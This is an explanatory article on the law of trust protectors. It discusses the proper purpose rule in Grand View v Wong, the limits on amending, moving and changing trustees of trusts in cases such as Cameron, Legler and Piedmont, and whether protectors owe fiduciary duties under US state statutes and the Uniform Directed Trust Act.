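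### Grand View v Wong

The brothers YC Wang and YT Wang built the Formosa Plastics Group into one of Taiwan's largest conglomerates. They had 17 children between them. On 10 May 2001 they had two trusts set up in Bermuda.

The Global Resource Trust was for the brothers' children and later descendants. It could last 100 years, and the descendants alive at the end would share whatever was left. Its main asset was a company holding about $90 million of Formosa shares.

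The Wang Family Trust was a purpose trust, which exists to carry out stated aims and has no beneficiaries, so despite its name it gave the family nothing. Its aims included the continued growth of the Formosa group and support for the brothers' charities. The trust's companies held Formosa shares worth about $567 million.

Clause 8 of the Global Resource Trust allowed the trustee to add or exclude "any person or class or description of persons" as beneficiaries. In September 2005 the trustee added Grand View, the trustee company of the Wang Family Trust, as a beneficiary and excluded all the brothers' descendants. It then resolved to transfer the entire fund to the Wang Family Trust and close the Global Resource Trust. Four of the five directors who made this decision were the brothers' children, so they were giving up their own prospects of benefiting.

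Their reasons were respectable, and both brothers supported the transfer. According to Susan Wang, one of the directors, the brothers had decided to keep their large personal shareholdings, which their children would eventually inherit. The brothers had wanted the family's trust to give the children a stake in the group's success, and the inheritance would now do that.

YC Wang's eldest son, Winston Wong, sued Grand View in 2018, after both brothers had died. Wong asked for judgment without a trial, so the courts assumed that Susan Wang's account was true. A Bermuda judge held that the transfer was invalid. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, but in December 2022 the Privy Council agreed with the judge. The shares were worth about $560 million by the time of the Bermuda appeal.

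#### How the judges found the purpose

Grand View, which was defending the transfer, won the argument about wording. Wong's lawyers said that "person" could not include the trustee of a purpose trust, but the trust document defined the word to include anyone acting in a fiduciary capacity. Nothing in clause 8 restricted whom the trustee could add or exclude.

The judges then compared the trustee's purpose with the purpose of clause 8. The trustee's purpose was a question of fact, and nobody disputed that its directors wanted to replace the family with the purpose trust and hand over the money to it. The purpose of the clause depended on what the settlors intended when the document was made, judged objectively from the document and its circumstances.

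The evidence suggested that the brothers meant the trust to benefit their family. Their descendants were the only people named as possible recipients during the trust's 100 years, and the only ones who would share the remainder. The trust document described a "private express trust" and provided for adult beneficiaries to negotiate the trustee's pay. The brothers had also created a separate trust for their wider aims on the same day and put far more money into it. The judges thought it striking that neither document linked the two trusts.

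Grand View replied that nobody would write "any person" unless they wanted the widest possible discretion. The judges reasoned that a drafter would choose wide words even for a power meant only to help the family, because it is hard to list in advance everyone a trustee might want to add or need to exclude. A trustee might want to add a descendant's spouse, unmarried partner or stepchild, or a charity to which a descendant felt a moral obligation. It might need to exclude someone whose inclusion created a tax problem for that person or for the other beneficiaries.

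The judges concluded that the purpose of clause 8 was to further the interests of one or more of the beneficiaries, but the trustee had used it to end all of their interests. Although another clause made the trustee's discretion "absolute and unfettered", even Grand View accepted that the proper purpose rule still applied. The parties agreed that an improper purpose would make the decision void, even after 17 years.

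#### Why the founders' wishes did not save the transfer

The brothers who had provided the money were alive in 2005 and wanted it to go to the purpose trust. The Bermuda Court of Appeal thought that following a settlor's wishes would not usually be a fraud on a power in a family trust. Grand View went further and argued that clause 8 existed to let the family trust's trustee do what the brothers wanted, or would have wanted, as circumstances changed.

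The Privy Council rejected both propositions. A trustee may consider a settlor's later wishes when choosing between proper uses of a power, but those wishes cannot be used to determine the power's purpose. Beneficiaries need to be able to tell what their rights under a trust are. A letter of wishes written at about the same time as the trust document, and meant to be read with it, could have counted as evidence of that purpose, but the brothers had not written one.

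The earlier evidence did not help Grand View either. In April 2001 the brothers had signed a memorandum stating that the assets of the proposed private trust "may be used for any purpose", but the next sentence described a plan to benefit their children. The brothers may have hoped that the trust would motivate those children, but nothing in the document ended the family's interests once the trustee thought they no longer needed motivating. The brothers' strong belief in giving to society also counted against Grand View, because they had created a trust for their descendants despite that belief.

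The brothers had given the money away in 2001. The result still seems harsh, because they had every reason to think the money was theirs to direct. But if their later views could redefine the power, the descendants' rights would have depended on whether the brothers changed their minds and then, for most of the century after their deaths, on a trustee's guess about what they would have thought. The trustee could have asked the court for guidance before making such a momentous decision but did not.

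#### The rigid rules that the judges refused to adopt

Wong's lawyers had asked for a stricter rule, that a power to amend could never be used to destroy a trust's basic character, or "substratum". Lawyers for Tony Wang, a son of YT Wang, proposed that every power in a family trust must benefit the existing beneficiaries unless the document expressly provided otherwise. The judges accepted neither as an absolute rule. They cited an Australian judgment for the point that modern trusts often allow fundamental changes to their structure and to who benefits.

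A settlor can therefore create a power to transform the trust completely, as long as the trust document and its circumstances show that the settlor intended this. Broad wording may not be enough, so a settlor who wants a protector to be able to turn a family trust into a charitable one should state that in the document as one of the power's purposes.

### Why the reasoning reaches protectors

A trustee held the clause 8 power, which was not strictly a power to amend. The trustee used it to change who fell within a class of beneficiaries, without changing the text of the trust. Reasoning from that power to a protector's rewriting of a clause takes two steps, one from trustee to protector and the other from changing the class to changing the text.

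The proper purpose rule applies to fiduciary powers, whoever holds them. The Privy Council took much of its law from cases about company directors, who may not issue shares for an improper purpose even if the company's rules let them issue as many as they like. It also relied on the 1987 *Courage* case, about three pension schemes that could be changed only with the agreement of a committee of management. The committee's power to agree was fiduciary, and its position was close to that of a protector whose consent a trustee needs. The judge held that the power to amend existed to promote the purposes of the schemes, not to alter those purposes.

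*Courage* is also relevant to the second step because it concerned amendments. The Privy Council said that a trust's purpose is central to working out the purpose of a power to amend it, and that there is "no doubt a strong presumption" against using such a power to alter the trust's purpose. A protector who made the same substitution by amendment would have faced at least as much difficulty as the Wangs' trustee.

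The limit is more open to argument if a protector's power is personal. The Privy Council was dealing with fiduciary powers. When it discussed an Australian case about a settlor's own non-fiduciary power to vary a trust, it treated the limit as a matter of interpreting the words. American courts are also free to disagree with the Privy Council. In *Schwartz v. Wellin*, an American judge resolved a dispute about an amendment almost entirely by reading the document.

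### Personal gain, and who can object

An amendment may benefit the protector directly, as when she adds herself as a beneficiary or raises her own fee. It may also benefit her relative, business partner or client. Drafters often try to prevent the obvious cases. The Wangs' trustee, for example, could delegate its power to add beneficiaries, but the delegate could not use it in favour of themselves or their creditors.

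A settlor can also knowingly accept a conflict of interest. Keith Wellin made his children both trustees and beneficiaries, and the District Court noted that South Dakota's highest court would remove a trustee in that position only for a demonstrated abuse of power. A protector whom the settlor had also named as a beneficiary could presumably rely on the same reasoning, but the argument would be much weaker if the settlor did not know that the protector stood to gain.

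An amendment can be void even if the people who make it gain nothing personally. In *Grand View*, the directors' decision was void although it lost them money.

Someone with the right to sue must also bring the case. The Fifth Circuit's *Ron v. Ron*, an unsigned 2020 federal appeal decision, arose from a dispute between a divorced couple, Suzanne and Avishai Ron. Suzanne alleged that community property, which spouses own together, had been fraudulently transferred to a trust for their three children. According to the legal site JD Supra, she had created the trust with Avishai as trustee and a friend as protector. She sued the protector for breach of fiduciary duty, alleging that the protector had improperly added Avishai as a beneficiary.

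The protector replied that he owed her no such duty. The trial court agreed that a Texas protector owes no fiduciary duty to the settlor, according to the legal site Probate Stars, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed, according to the law firm McGuireWoods's *Recent Cases of Interest to Fiduciaries* (2021). The ruling determines whether a settlor can sue a protector for breach of a duty owed to her, but not whether this protector was entitled to add the husband. The children would have had more reason to raise that question, since a new beneficiary could reduce what was left for them.

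A protector may even be able to discourage beneficiaries from objecting. According to *Trust Protector's Amendment Challenged By Beneficiaries*, the protector's first amendment in the Bates case automatically disinherited anyone who challenged the trust. When the former wife and daughters challenged his second amendment, the probate judge ruled that they had triggered this clause and would receive nothing. The Court of Appeals reversed that ruling and sent the case back, but few beneficiaries would risk their inheritance to find out whether an amendment was valid.

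### Three amendments to an education trust

Suppose a settlor called Ruth dies leaving $10 million in trust for the education of her descendants. The trustee may pay up to $40,000 a year for each student. Ruth's friend Helen is the protector and holds her power as a fiduciary. She may "make any change that serves education" by giving the trustee 30 days' written notice and then signing a deed. Twenty years later, Helen proposes three amendments.

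| Test | Index the cap to inflation | Pay for job training | Add Helen's nephew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Covered | Probably covered | Arguably covered |
| Steps | Notice and deed | Notice and deed | Notice and deed |
| Purpose | Proper, unless Ruth meant the cap to ration the fund | Proper if the training is genuine | Improper |
| Gain to Helen | None | None, unless she has a stake in the provider | Her family benefits |
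| Likely result | Valid | Valid | Invalid |

Indexing the cap is the easiest change to defend because it keeps the trust serving the purpose Ruth set it up for. With inflation at 3% a year, $40,000 after 20 years buys only what about $22,000 bought at the start. A cap that kept pace would now be about $72,000.

Before she signs, Helen should check whether the fund has grown. Ten students at the old cap cost $400,000 a year, or 4% of the original fund. At the new cap they would cost about $720,000, which could leave nothing for the youngest descendants if the fund has not grown. She should also check whether Ruth set the cap to make the money last. If Ruth wrote a letter alongside the trust document explaining that she wanted the cap to cover a year at a good university, that would support the amendment. If Ruth instead wrote that $40,000 was a firm limit to protect later generations, Helen's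 case would be much weaker. Even if the change is sensible, a beneficiary could challenge it if Helen forgot to notify the trustee.

Most of the argument over job training will be about the word "education". A course that qualifies Ruth's grandson as an electrician fits its ordinary meaning. If the rest of the document refers only to universities and degrees, a court might read the word more narrowly. Unless it does, the amendment furthers the same purpose for a descendant who doesn't want a degree. The answer would change if Helen wanted to let the trustee subsidise wages at a family business by calling the employees trainees. Helen could reduce that risk by limiting payments to recognised courses.

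Ruth created the trust for the education of her own descendants. The nephew is not one of them, and everything he receives leaves less for them. Helen could argue that paying for his degree "serves education", and on a literal reading she might be right, just as Grand View was right about "any person", but she would still be using the power to benefit an outsider. She would also have a personal reason for doing so, especially if she would otherwise be paying his tuition herself.

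Her case would be stronger if the nephew had become the stepson of one of Ruth's grandchildren. Adding him could then help a descendant responsible for his education, which is close to one of the proper uses the Privy Council suggested for clause 8. Helen would still have a conflict of interest, so she would be wise to ask a court to approve the amendment before the trustee paid anything.

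## What happens when a protector moves the trust or replaces its trustee?

A protector who moves a trust or replaces its trustee can affect the beneficiaries as much as an amendment would, even though the trust document stays the same. A move can change whether a beneficiary's creditors can reach the money, how much tax the trust pays, how long it may last and what the trustee has to tell the family, because these depend on local law. Replacing the trustee can also change what the beneficiaries receive, because the document leaves many decisions to the trustee. For example, one trustee might read "may pay for her education" as a reason to fund a master's degree, and its replacement might refuse.

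Some of these effects require more than moving the trust. Some states, unlike Florida, let a settlor remove the trustee's duty to account, so a protector who moved a Florida trust to one of them might then be able to amend the trust to remove that duty. Extending the trust's life usually requires an amendment too, because many trust documents set their own end date. Tax savings are uncertain because states differ in what makes a trust taxable there. A state that taxes a trust based on where the settlor lived when he created it may continue to do so after the trustee has left.

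### The place, the law and the court

Lawyers call a trust's legal home its situs, a word they use loosely for three things. The place of administration is where the trustee works and keeps the trust's records. The governing law determines how the document is interpreted and what duties the trustee has. Jurisdiction is a court's authority to give orders about the trust or to the people involved in it. A protector may be able to change one of these without changing the others.

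The trust in the Royal Court of Jersey's *In the Matter of the Piedmont Trust* (2015) moved in stages. It began in 2000 under Cayman Islands law, with a trustee based there. A Jersey company took over as trustee in October 2008 but ran the trust under Cayman law until a deed changed the governing law in February 2011.

Even a court with clear jurisdiction may be unable to do much if the property has gone elsewhere. *Crociani v Crociani* (Rajah and Robinson, 2018) describes a family trust with about $180 million in 2010. Everything except a promissory note for about $32 million went to one of its trustees, Edoarda Crociani. A company in Mauritius ended up with the note and refused to submit to the Jersey court hearing the family's case. Trustees brought this about, but a protector who moves a trust to another country runs the same risk.

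Before moving a trust, a protector should check what the power covers. A clause that allows a new place of administration may not allow a new governing law, and some clauses require another person's consent. The protector then has to compare the two legal systems and take tax advice, since some countries charge tax when a trust leaves.

The next step is to find a willing trustee in the new place. The old trustee resigns, or the protector removes it, and it transfers the bank accounts, shares and records to its successor. If the governing law will also change, whoever holds the power to change it signs a deed and rewrites any clause that depends on the old law. It may be worth asking a court to approve the move if someone is likely to object.

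### The Cameron trusts leave California

The best-known American dispute about moving a trust concerned child support. The Supreme Court of South Dakota decided it in 2019, in *In the Matter of the Cleopatra Cameron Gift Trust*. Arthur Cameron, who died in 2001, left money in trusts for his daughter Cleopatra. Each trust had a spendthrift clause, which stops a beneficiary's creditors from taking trust money before the trustee pays it out.

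Cleopatra was receiving $40,000 a month from the trusts when her husband, Christopher Pallanck, filed for divorce in California in January 2009. The family court gave him custody of their two children and ordered her to pay support. It also ordered the trustee to pay him directly, which a California statute allows for child and spousal support despite a spendthrift clause. The final judgment, in October 2010, set child support at $8,786 a month.

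In July 2012 Cleopatra herself moved the trusts to South Dakota, using a power the trust document gave her. A California judgment had required the trustee to pay her former husband, and she could choose a state whose law was much friendlier to her. She did not get a South Dakota trustee until 2014, when she also asked a court there to approve the move and some amendments.

A protector first appears in the court's account in about November 2016, when a company called Empire Trust took the role. The trustee was still paying Christopher then, more than four years after the move. Empire reviewed the spendthrift clause, decided that the payments violated it, and noted that the trusts were running out of money quickly. It refused to go along with the payments, and in January 2017 the trustee, Trident, stopped making them. Cleopatra then asked the South Dakota court whether the trusts were allowed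 to pay Christopher directly.

In *Matter of Cleopatra Cameron Irrevocable Gift Trust, Dated May 26, 1998*, Nenno (2020) summarises the result as a beneficiary shielding the trusts from child support claims by changing their situs. This is accurate but omits the protector. The move made a different set of laws available, and nobody acted on them until Empire objected.

The Supreme Court ruled against Christopher in June 2019. The US Constitution requires each state to give "full faith and credit" to the judgments of other states, even if its own judges think them wrong, but a state may use its own methods to enforce them. The court treated Cleopatra's duty to pay support as the judgment and the order to her trustee as a way of collecting the money. Christopher's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the order was a method of enforcement.

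South Dakota law therefore decided whether Christopher could collect in this way, and the state's legislature had already barred creditors from reaching money protected by a spendthrift clause. In 2007 it had also told judges not to consult a section of the *Restatement of Trusts*, an influential summary of American law, that makes an exception for child support.

The children's position was unusual because they were also secondary beneficiaries of the trusts. Their court-appointed guardian sided with the trustee, presumably because money paid out as support now would leave less for them later.

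*Cameron* is narrower than its reputation suggests. Cleopatra still owed the support, and the California court could still pursue her for it. The judges rejected Trident's wider argument because it would have freed a trust from every earlier court order as soon as it moved to South Dakota. They expressed no opinion on whether Empire and Trident had been entitled to stop the payments before a court released them, so a protector who did the same today could not rely on *Cameron*.

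The result also depended on which state Cleopatra chose. McGuireWoods reports that in May 2019, a month before the *Cameron* decision, a Florida appeals court let a creditor collect child support from a father's special needs trust despite its spendthrift clause.

For this reason, some lawyers recommend giving a protector the power to move the trust. CunninghamLegal's *Important Case Discussion*, a page on the law firm's website, suggests a protector who can move a trust from California to a jurisdiction that protects it from creditors. Cleopatra was protecting her own money, but a protector with a fiduciary power would need to show that the move served the beneficiaries and was a proper use of the power. A move made years before any claim would be easier to defend than one made the week after a support order.

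### A widow appoints her own company

A trustee with wide discretion can decide who gets the money, so choosing the trustee can matter as much as choosing the beneficiaries. In *Legler v Formannoij* (2024), the Supreme Court of New Zealand considered the case of a widow who used a power to appoint trustees after her husband died. She held the power as the last remaining trustee, and no protector was involved, but many protectors hold the same power.

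Ricco Legler and his partner Marina Formannoij, whom he later married, set up the Kaahu Trust in 2008. The first trustees were the couple and a company run by their accountant. The trustees could pay the money to Ricco, Marina or Ricco's three children from an earlier marriage. According to the accountant, Kaahu was meant for the couple, while a second trust, Horowai, was for the children. Horowai owned a forest.

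Ricco held the power to appoint trustees but never used his right to nominate someone to hold it after him. When he died in a gliding accident in November 2017, the power passed to the remaining trustees. His daughter Laila's lawyers asked for information, criticised the accountant's work and proposed Laila as a trustee. The accountant's company resigned on 21 November 2019, leaving Marina as the sole trustee.

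The trust document barred a sole trustee from doing anything except appointing another trustee, and it required at least one trustee to be independent of the beneficiaries. Neither rule applied where "a corporate body is the sole Trustee". Marina was the only director of a new company, Kaahu Trustee Ltd. On 27 November she appointed it as trustee and resigned.

In March 2020 the company paid her NZ$1 million and then gave her all the other assets except a house worth $4 million to $5 million. It removed the children and Horowai as beneficiaries and named Marina to receive whatever remained when the trust ended. It also forgave a debt of about $3.7 million that Horowai supposedly owed, although Marina later accepted that $3 million of this had been a gift. The company did all this with powers the document already gave the trustee.

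The children challenged only the appointment of the company, not the March decisions. They accepted that the wording of the document allowed the appointment, but argued that Marina had made it to benefit herself at their expense. The case therefore depended largely on what Marina had intended on 27 November 2019.

In December 2024 the court ruled for Marina by four judges to one. The majority agreed that the March decisions could suggest a plan, but thought the rest of the evidence pointed against one. Marina had become sole trustee by chance. She had approached a lawyer, who declined the job, and a professional trustee company, whose fees she thought excessive. Her new lawyers then suggested using a company of her own instead, and told her in writing that it would have to consider every beneficiary. The options they described then included leaving part of the fund in the trust. The trial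 judge had also found her a sincere witness.

Chief Justice Winkelmann disagreed, reading the document as requiring some independent judgment in the trustees' decisions. She saw no logic in stopping Marina from acting alone while letting her do so through a company. She thought the power was meant for finding a trustee who could provide that independent judgment, and that Marina had used it to take complete control. The majority replied that if the document allowed a trustee under Marina's control, it could not be improper in itself for her to want that control.

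The Chief Justice's reading is more persuasive, because the other one leaves the rule about an independent trustee with very little effect. The majority did not endorse that other reading, but treated the point as conceded. It also left open whether it would have been improper for her to intend to benefit herself at the children's expense, and did not rule out that a person could misuse the power by appointing a trustee in order to have it act improperly. *Legler* is therefore weak support for a protector who wants to install a compliant trustee. It also shows why beneficiaries should challenge what a new trustee does with the money as well as its appointment.

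### A protector picks a company he knows little about

In the *Piedmont* case the protector was a man of 93, whom the court calls "the father". He was also a beneficiary, along with his children and grandchildren. On 31 January 2014 he signed deeds replacing the Jersey trustees of the Piedmont Trust and a smaller trust, Riviera, with a New Zealand company, Kairos Trustees (NZ) Limited.

The old trustees had no warning of Kairos's appointment. They asked Kairos for information that trust companies routinely exchange. The reply took more than a month and did not describe the directors' careers. One man ultimately owned Kairos, and its three directors lived in New Zealand, Italy and the Isle of Man. When the trustees asked further questions, Kairos told them that its appointment did not need their approval. They asked the father why he had chosen Kairos, got no explanation and went to court.

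Everyone accepted that the father had followed the formalities and that the power was fiduciary. The Royal Court of Jersey held that he had to act in good faith and in the interests of the beneficiaries as a whole, without an ulterior purpose. He also had to consider the relevant matters and no others, and reach a decision that a reasonable person in his position could have reached. The court would not overrule him merely because it would have chosen someone else.

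He failed to meet even this fairly generous standard. He did not appear to have looked into Kairos's experience or finances before appointing it. His only stated reason for choosing it was advice that New Zealand was on a "white list" of approved jurisdictions and Jersey was not. He turned out to mean approval by the Italian authorities, but none of the beneficiaries lived in Italy.

The court declared the appointment invalid. The lawyers agreed that the removal of the old trustees was also invalid, because the father had done both in the same deed. A later judgment of the Royal Court of Jersey records that the old trustees were still in office.

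By the time of the hearing nobody wanted Kairos any more, and Kairos took no part, so the judges heard little in its favour. The problem was that the father had no evidence that the company was suitable, though the judges stressed that they were not calling it unsuitable. A protector who had collected the basic documents and recorded why the company suited this family might well have had his choice upheld, even if it was mediocre.

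The father's two sons had meanwhile taken over as protectors of both trusts. Their sister, who was in litigation with them in the United States, objected. *Royal Court of Jersey sets aside trustee and protector appointments*, a note from the London barristers' chambers XXIV, reports that the court set aside the sons' appointments too.

The old trustees' questions probably saved the family a lot of trouble. If a court finds an appointment invalid after the new trustee has started work, someone has to sort out the payments and contracts it has already made. The same court faced this problem in *Z Trust* in 2016. According to Carey Olsen's *The Royal Court of Jersey clarifies its powers to ratify actions*, the court set aside the appointment of trustees and then had to work out how far it could approve what they had already done.

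### At will, for cause or only in an emergency

A settlor can make a trustee easy or hard to remove. Suppose the trustee of Ruth's $10 million education trust takes three months to pay a tuition bill and charges 1.5% of the fund, or $150,000, a year. Helen, the protector, wants to hire a cheaper company.

If the document lets Helen remove the trustee at will, she can do so without proving that it did anything wrong. The Riviera document, for example, let the protector remove any trustee "with or without cause". Such a clause protects a family against a trustee that is slow, expensive or stubborn but has not clearly broken any rule. The risk is that the trustee will try too hard to please Helen. If she hints that it should pay for her nephew's degree, refusing could cost it $150,000 a year.

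A fiduciary protector needs good reasons even under an at-will clause. Helen does not have to prove fault to the trustee, but she still owes the beneficiaries a properly considered decision. The father's decision failed even though his power over the Riviera trustees was as wide as a drafter could make it.

Such a clause can also cause trouble when a beneficiary holds the power. Edmonds Judd's *Supreme Court*, a law firm's note on a New Zealand relationship property case, explains why the judges did not treat Mr Pinney's powers over a trust as his own property. One important reason was that he could not take sole control of the trust by appointing and removing trustees. If he could have, a former partner would have had a better argument for a share.

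A for-cause clause lets Helen remove the trustee only on listed grounds, such as dishonesty, insolvency or a serious breach of duty. The trustee can then refuse to pay for the nephew with less fear of being removed. But Helen may be unable to remove the slow trustee, because a three-month delay might not count as a serious breach. If the trustee disputes the ground, it may stay in charge of the money during the dispute and pay its lawyers from the fund. The settlor can shorten such disputes by naming an outsider to decide them.

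The choice between these two clauses depends on whether the settlor is more worried about a bad trustee who won't leave or a protector who pressures a good one. Ruth knew Helen well, so she might reasonably have let Helen remove a trustee at will but allowed any successor to do so only for cause.

An emergency clause applies only to events such as war, a government's seizure of property or the collapse of the trustee, so it does not help Helen, whose trustee is merely slow. Some offshore documents make the change of trustee automatic, so that a company in a threatened country loses office before anyone can force it to hand over the assets. An automatic change can leave people unsure whether the emergency has happened, and therefore who the trustee is.

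The Kaahu document had an automatic clause of this sort. A corporate trustee lost office immediately if outsiders or the operation of law changed its control or management, and reversing the change did not restore it to office. Marina's lawyers worried that merely dropping off the companies register might disqualify her company, so they arranged for her to personally hold the power to appoint trustees.

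Whichever clause a settlor chooses, it should also cover the trustee's successor. The Riviera document prevented a gap by keeping a sole trustee in office until the protector appointed a new one. The Piedmont document required any new trustee to be a company, and the Kaahu document relaxed its safeguards if the new trustee was one. Kairos and Marina's company were both companies, but a company isn't necessarily competent or independent. A settlor could instead require a licensed trust company that no beneficiary or protector controls. That would have ruled out Marina's company and required the father to find out more about Kairos before he signed.

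## Does a protector owe fiduciary duties?

The father in the *Piedmont* case lost because everyone accepted that his power to choose trustees was fiduciary. If the power had been personal, he would hardly have needed a reason for choosing Kairos. An American protector's power may be fiduciary or personal, depending on the state, the trust document and the power itself. Morley and Sitkoff, who led the drafting of the Uniform Directed Trust Act, report that the great majority of state directed trust statutes treat the protector as a fiduciary of some kind. But some of these statutes let the settlor remove the duties, and a few states presume that the protector is not a fiduciary.

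### What the answer changes

Suppose Ruth's trust document also lets Helen raise or lower each student's yearly limit. Ruth's grandson Ben is rude to Helen at a wedding, and she cuts his limit from $40,000 to $10,000 for the three years of his degree.

If Helen is a fiduciary, Ben can ask a court to examine her reasons. A grudge is irrelevant to the interests she must serve, so the court could restore his limit and might order her to make good the $90,000 he has lost. If her power is personal, Ben has fewer grounds for a challenge. He could argue that Ruth never meant the limit to be a punishment, which would make the cut a misuse of the power under the proper purpose rule. But he could not complain merely that Helen was unfair or had not thought about the decision. Even if he won, he might get his limit back but no compensation from her.

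A court can also remove a protector who is no longer protecting the beneficiaries. *Trust Protectors: A Look at Recent Cases* describes the *K Trust* case, which the Royal Court of Jersey decided in December 2015. The protector, a close friend of the settlor, had fallen out with the settlor's widow, who was the primary beneficiary, and refused to retire. The trustee acknowledged that the trust would be unworkable until he was replaced. The court found that he was not protecting the beneficiaries' interests and removed him.

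The right to sue a protector usually belongs to the people to whom the protector owes a duty, normally the beneficiaries. That is why Suzanne Ron, who sued as the settlor, failed in her claim against her trust's protector in Texas. A duty also matters when the complaint is that the protector did nothing, as in the Missouri case *McLean v. Davis*, because someone with no duty to act can hardly be liable for failing to act.

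The answer also affects the trustee. Under one common rule, a trustee must follow a protector's direction unless it is manifestly contrary to the trust's terms or the trustee knows it would be a serious breach of the protector's fiduciary duty. If the protector has no fiduciary duty, the trustee loses the second ground for refusing.

The strongest practical objection to imposing duties is that good candidates may turn the job down. The Uniform Directed Trust Act addresses this concern for doctors. A trust document may ask a physician to decide whether a beneficiary is sober enough to receive money, which gives the physician a power over the trust. Because doctors might otherwise refuse, the Act frees health professionals acting in that capacity from duty and liability under the Act, unless the settlor provides otherwise. The rules of medical ethics still apply. A family friend gets no similar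 exemption, although she may be just as worried about a lawsuit and less likely to have insurance.

### The rules in different states

Under section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code, anyone other than a beneficiary who held a power to direct a trustee or modify a trust was presumptively a fiduciary. The holder had to act in good faith, with regard to the trust's purposes and the beneficiaries' interests, and was liable for losses from a breach.

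The Uniform Law Commission deleted the key part of section 808 in April 2018 and pointed states to the newer Act. Morley and Sitkoff attribute the old section's failure to its rule on when trustees should refuse a direction. No state that had legislated specifically on directed trusts had chosen that standard. Many states had enacted section 808 with the rest of the Code and left it in force, so the presumption can still apply there.

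Arizona's statute, by contrast, provides that a protector is not liable or accountable as a trustee or fiduciary unless the trust document makes her so. Alaska also presumes that a protector is not a fiduciary. An amendment can still be challenged despite this presumption. In *Bates v. Bates*, an Arizona case, the family could still try to prove undue influence.

In Texas, a protector is a fiduciary even if the trust document provides otherwise, with one exception. The settlor may make the role non-fiduciary if the protector's only power is to appoint and remove trustees, advisers and other office-holders, and the protector does not use it to appoint herself. A protector who can also amend the trust for tax reasons is therefore still a fiduciary.

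South Dakota also has a mixed rule, but it depends on a person's category. A "trust protector" is not a fiduciary by default, while an "investment trust advisor" or "distribution trust advisor" must be one. One person can belong to all three categories at once. Morley and Sitkoff point out that the categories are also poorly drawn, since the statute defines a protector as any person whom the document appoints as a protector.

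| Law | Starting point | What the settlor may change |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 808 | Fiduciary, unless a beneficiary | May rebut the presumption |
| Uniform Directed Trust Act | Fiduciary | May reduce the duties only as far as a trustee's |
| Delaware | Fiduciary | May remove the duties |
| Texas | Fiduciary | May remove the duties only if the protector does no more than appoint and remove office-holders |
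| Arizona and Alaska | Not a fiduciary | May impose duties |
| South Dakota | Protector not a fiduciary, but investment and distribution advisers are | May impose duties on the protector |

Huber calls the state statutes "diverse, inconsistent, and, arguably, incomplete" and notes that few American cases interpret them. *Fiduciary Liability and Directed Trusts* (2022), a survey of state rules, has a separate heading for jurisdictions where the law is unsettled.

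### What the Uniform Directed Trust Act does

The drafters of the Act wanted to bring some order to these rules. According to *B25-0225* (2023), a bill to adopt the Act in Washington, D.C., sixteen states had enacted it by then. Pennsylvania's version took effect in October 2024, and the Oklahoma Bar Journal (2025) reports that Oklahoma's followed on 1 November. That makes at least eighteen states.

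The Act applies to any "power over a trust" that someone holds while not serving as a trustee, apart from a few exclusions. The holder is a trust director whatever the document calls her. The official comments list many examples, including powers to choose investments, amend or end the trust, move it, set the trustee's pay and veto the trustee's decisions. The Act does not itself grant any of these powers, so a settlor has to write them into the document.

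But once a settlor has granted a power, the director by default also gets any further power "appropriate" to using it. These further powers might include hiring a lawyer, recovering reasonable costs or bringing a lawsuit. The drafters had *Schwartz v. Wellin* in mind, where the judge would not let the protector sue Keith Wellin's children. Under the Act, a protector in Schwartz's position might be able to sue if the lawsuit was an appropriate way to use a power he already had.

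#### A trustee's duties for someone who is not a trustee

Under Section 8, a director has the same fiduciary duty and liability as a trustee would have "in a like position and under similar circumstances". Maine Legislature's *Duty and liability of trust director* and Vermont General Assembly's *Duty and liability of trust director* enact this rule in nearly the same words. If Helen holds a power alone, she has the duties of a sole trustee when she uses it or decides not to, and if she shares it, she has the duties of a cotrustee.

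Section 8 is useful because most state statutes call the protector a fiduciary without specifying what kind, and company directors, agents and trustees are all fiduciaries with rather different duties. Under it, Helen's lawyer can look up how courts have treated trustees who faced similar decisions. The section also adjusts to local law. If a state lets a settlor relieve the trustee of its duty to inform the beneficiaries, the settlor can relieve the trust director of that duty too.

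The settlor may reduce a director's duties no further than a trustee's. In a state that follows the Uniform Trust Code, a clause excusing a trustee from liability does not cover bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests. So if Ruth wrote that Helen "shall not be liable for anything she does as protector", the clause would probably protect Helen from paying for an honest mistake about Ben's limit, but it would not cover a cut she made out of spite. Because the clause limits only her liability, a court could presumably still reverse the cut or remove her.

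The Maine Legislature's *LD 1468*, the bill that brought the Act to Maine, reprints the official comments. The comments quote the *Restatement of Trusts* for the principle that public policy limits how much misconduct a settlor can excuse in a trustee. The Act's drafters saw no reason to hold a director to a lower minimum standard.

The minimum depends on state law, however, and some legislatures have been lowering it for trustees. Greenleaf Trust's *What's Happened to Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports the lawyer Carol Harrington's warning that if a settlor in South Dakota can remove even good faith as a standard, it might be possible to eliminate a trustee's fiduciary duties altogether. A Kansas act, *House Bill No. 2590* (Kansas Secretary of State, 2026), lets a trust document expand, restrict or eliminate certain general rules. In a state with the Uniform Act, any cut to the trustee's minimum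 duties also lowers the director's, even if the legislature doesn't mention protectors.

#### How the duties apply to an amendment

Trustees seldom rewrite the trusts they run, so it is not obvious what a trustee's duties require of someone with a power to amend. Under the official comment on section 8, courts should apply the duties of loyalty and prudence in a way that suits the context, including the trust's terms and purposes and the director's particular powers.

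This leaves a good deal to judges, but it allows a director to make some amendments that hurt a beneficiary. A settlor who lets a director reduce someone's interest must expect some beneficiaries to lose. Loyalty still limits how the director may use the powers the trust's wording grants. If Helen lowers Ben's limit because the fund is running out, she could be acting loyally even though Ben is worse off, but she would breach her duty if she made the same cut out of spite.

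The comments also allow a "springing" power, which a director has to consider using only when a particular event occurs. For example, a settlor could let a director order a payment only after a beneficiary has asked for one, so the director has no duty to act until the request arrives. This is a better way to reassure a friend who is nervous about the role than telling her she has no duties, because it reduces what she has to do but still requires her to decide properly once the event occurs.

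#### The powers the Act leaves out

Section 5 excludes five kinds of power. Some of the exclusions are uncontroversial. Someone who can still revoke her own trust does not owe herself fiduciary duties, and a beneficiary whose power affects only her own interest may use it as she likes. Another exclusion covers powers that must be non-fiduciary for federal tax purposes, such as a power to swap the trust's assets for others of equal value.

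The exclusion for powers to appoint or remove a trustee or a trust director is harder to defend. The drafters reasoned that such clauses were common long before directed trusts and did not want to disturb them. Under the prevailing American rule, the holder of such a power only has to follow the document's requirements and, if there are none, can remove a trustee without cause. In a state that has adopted the Act, Helen could therefore dismiss a trustee and choose a successor without owing the duties of a trust director, a freedom the father in *Piedmont* did not have in Jersey.

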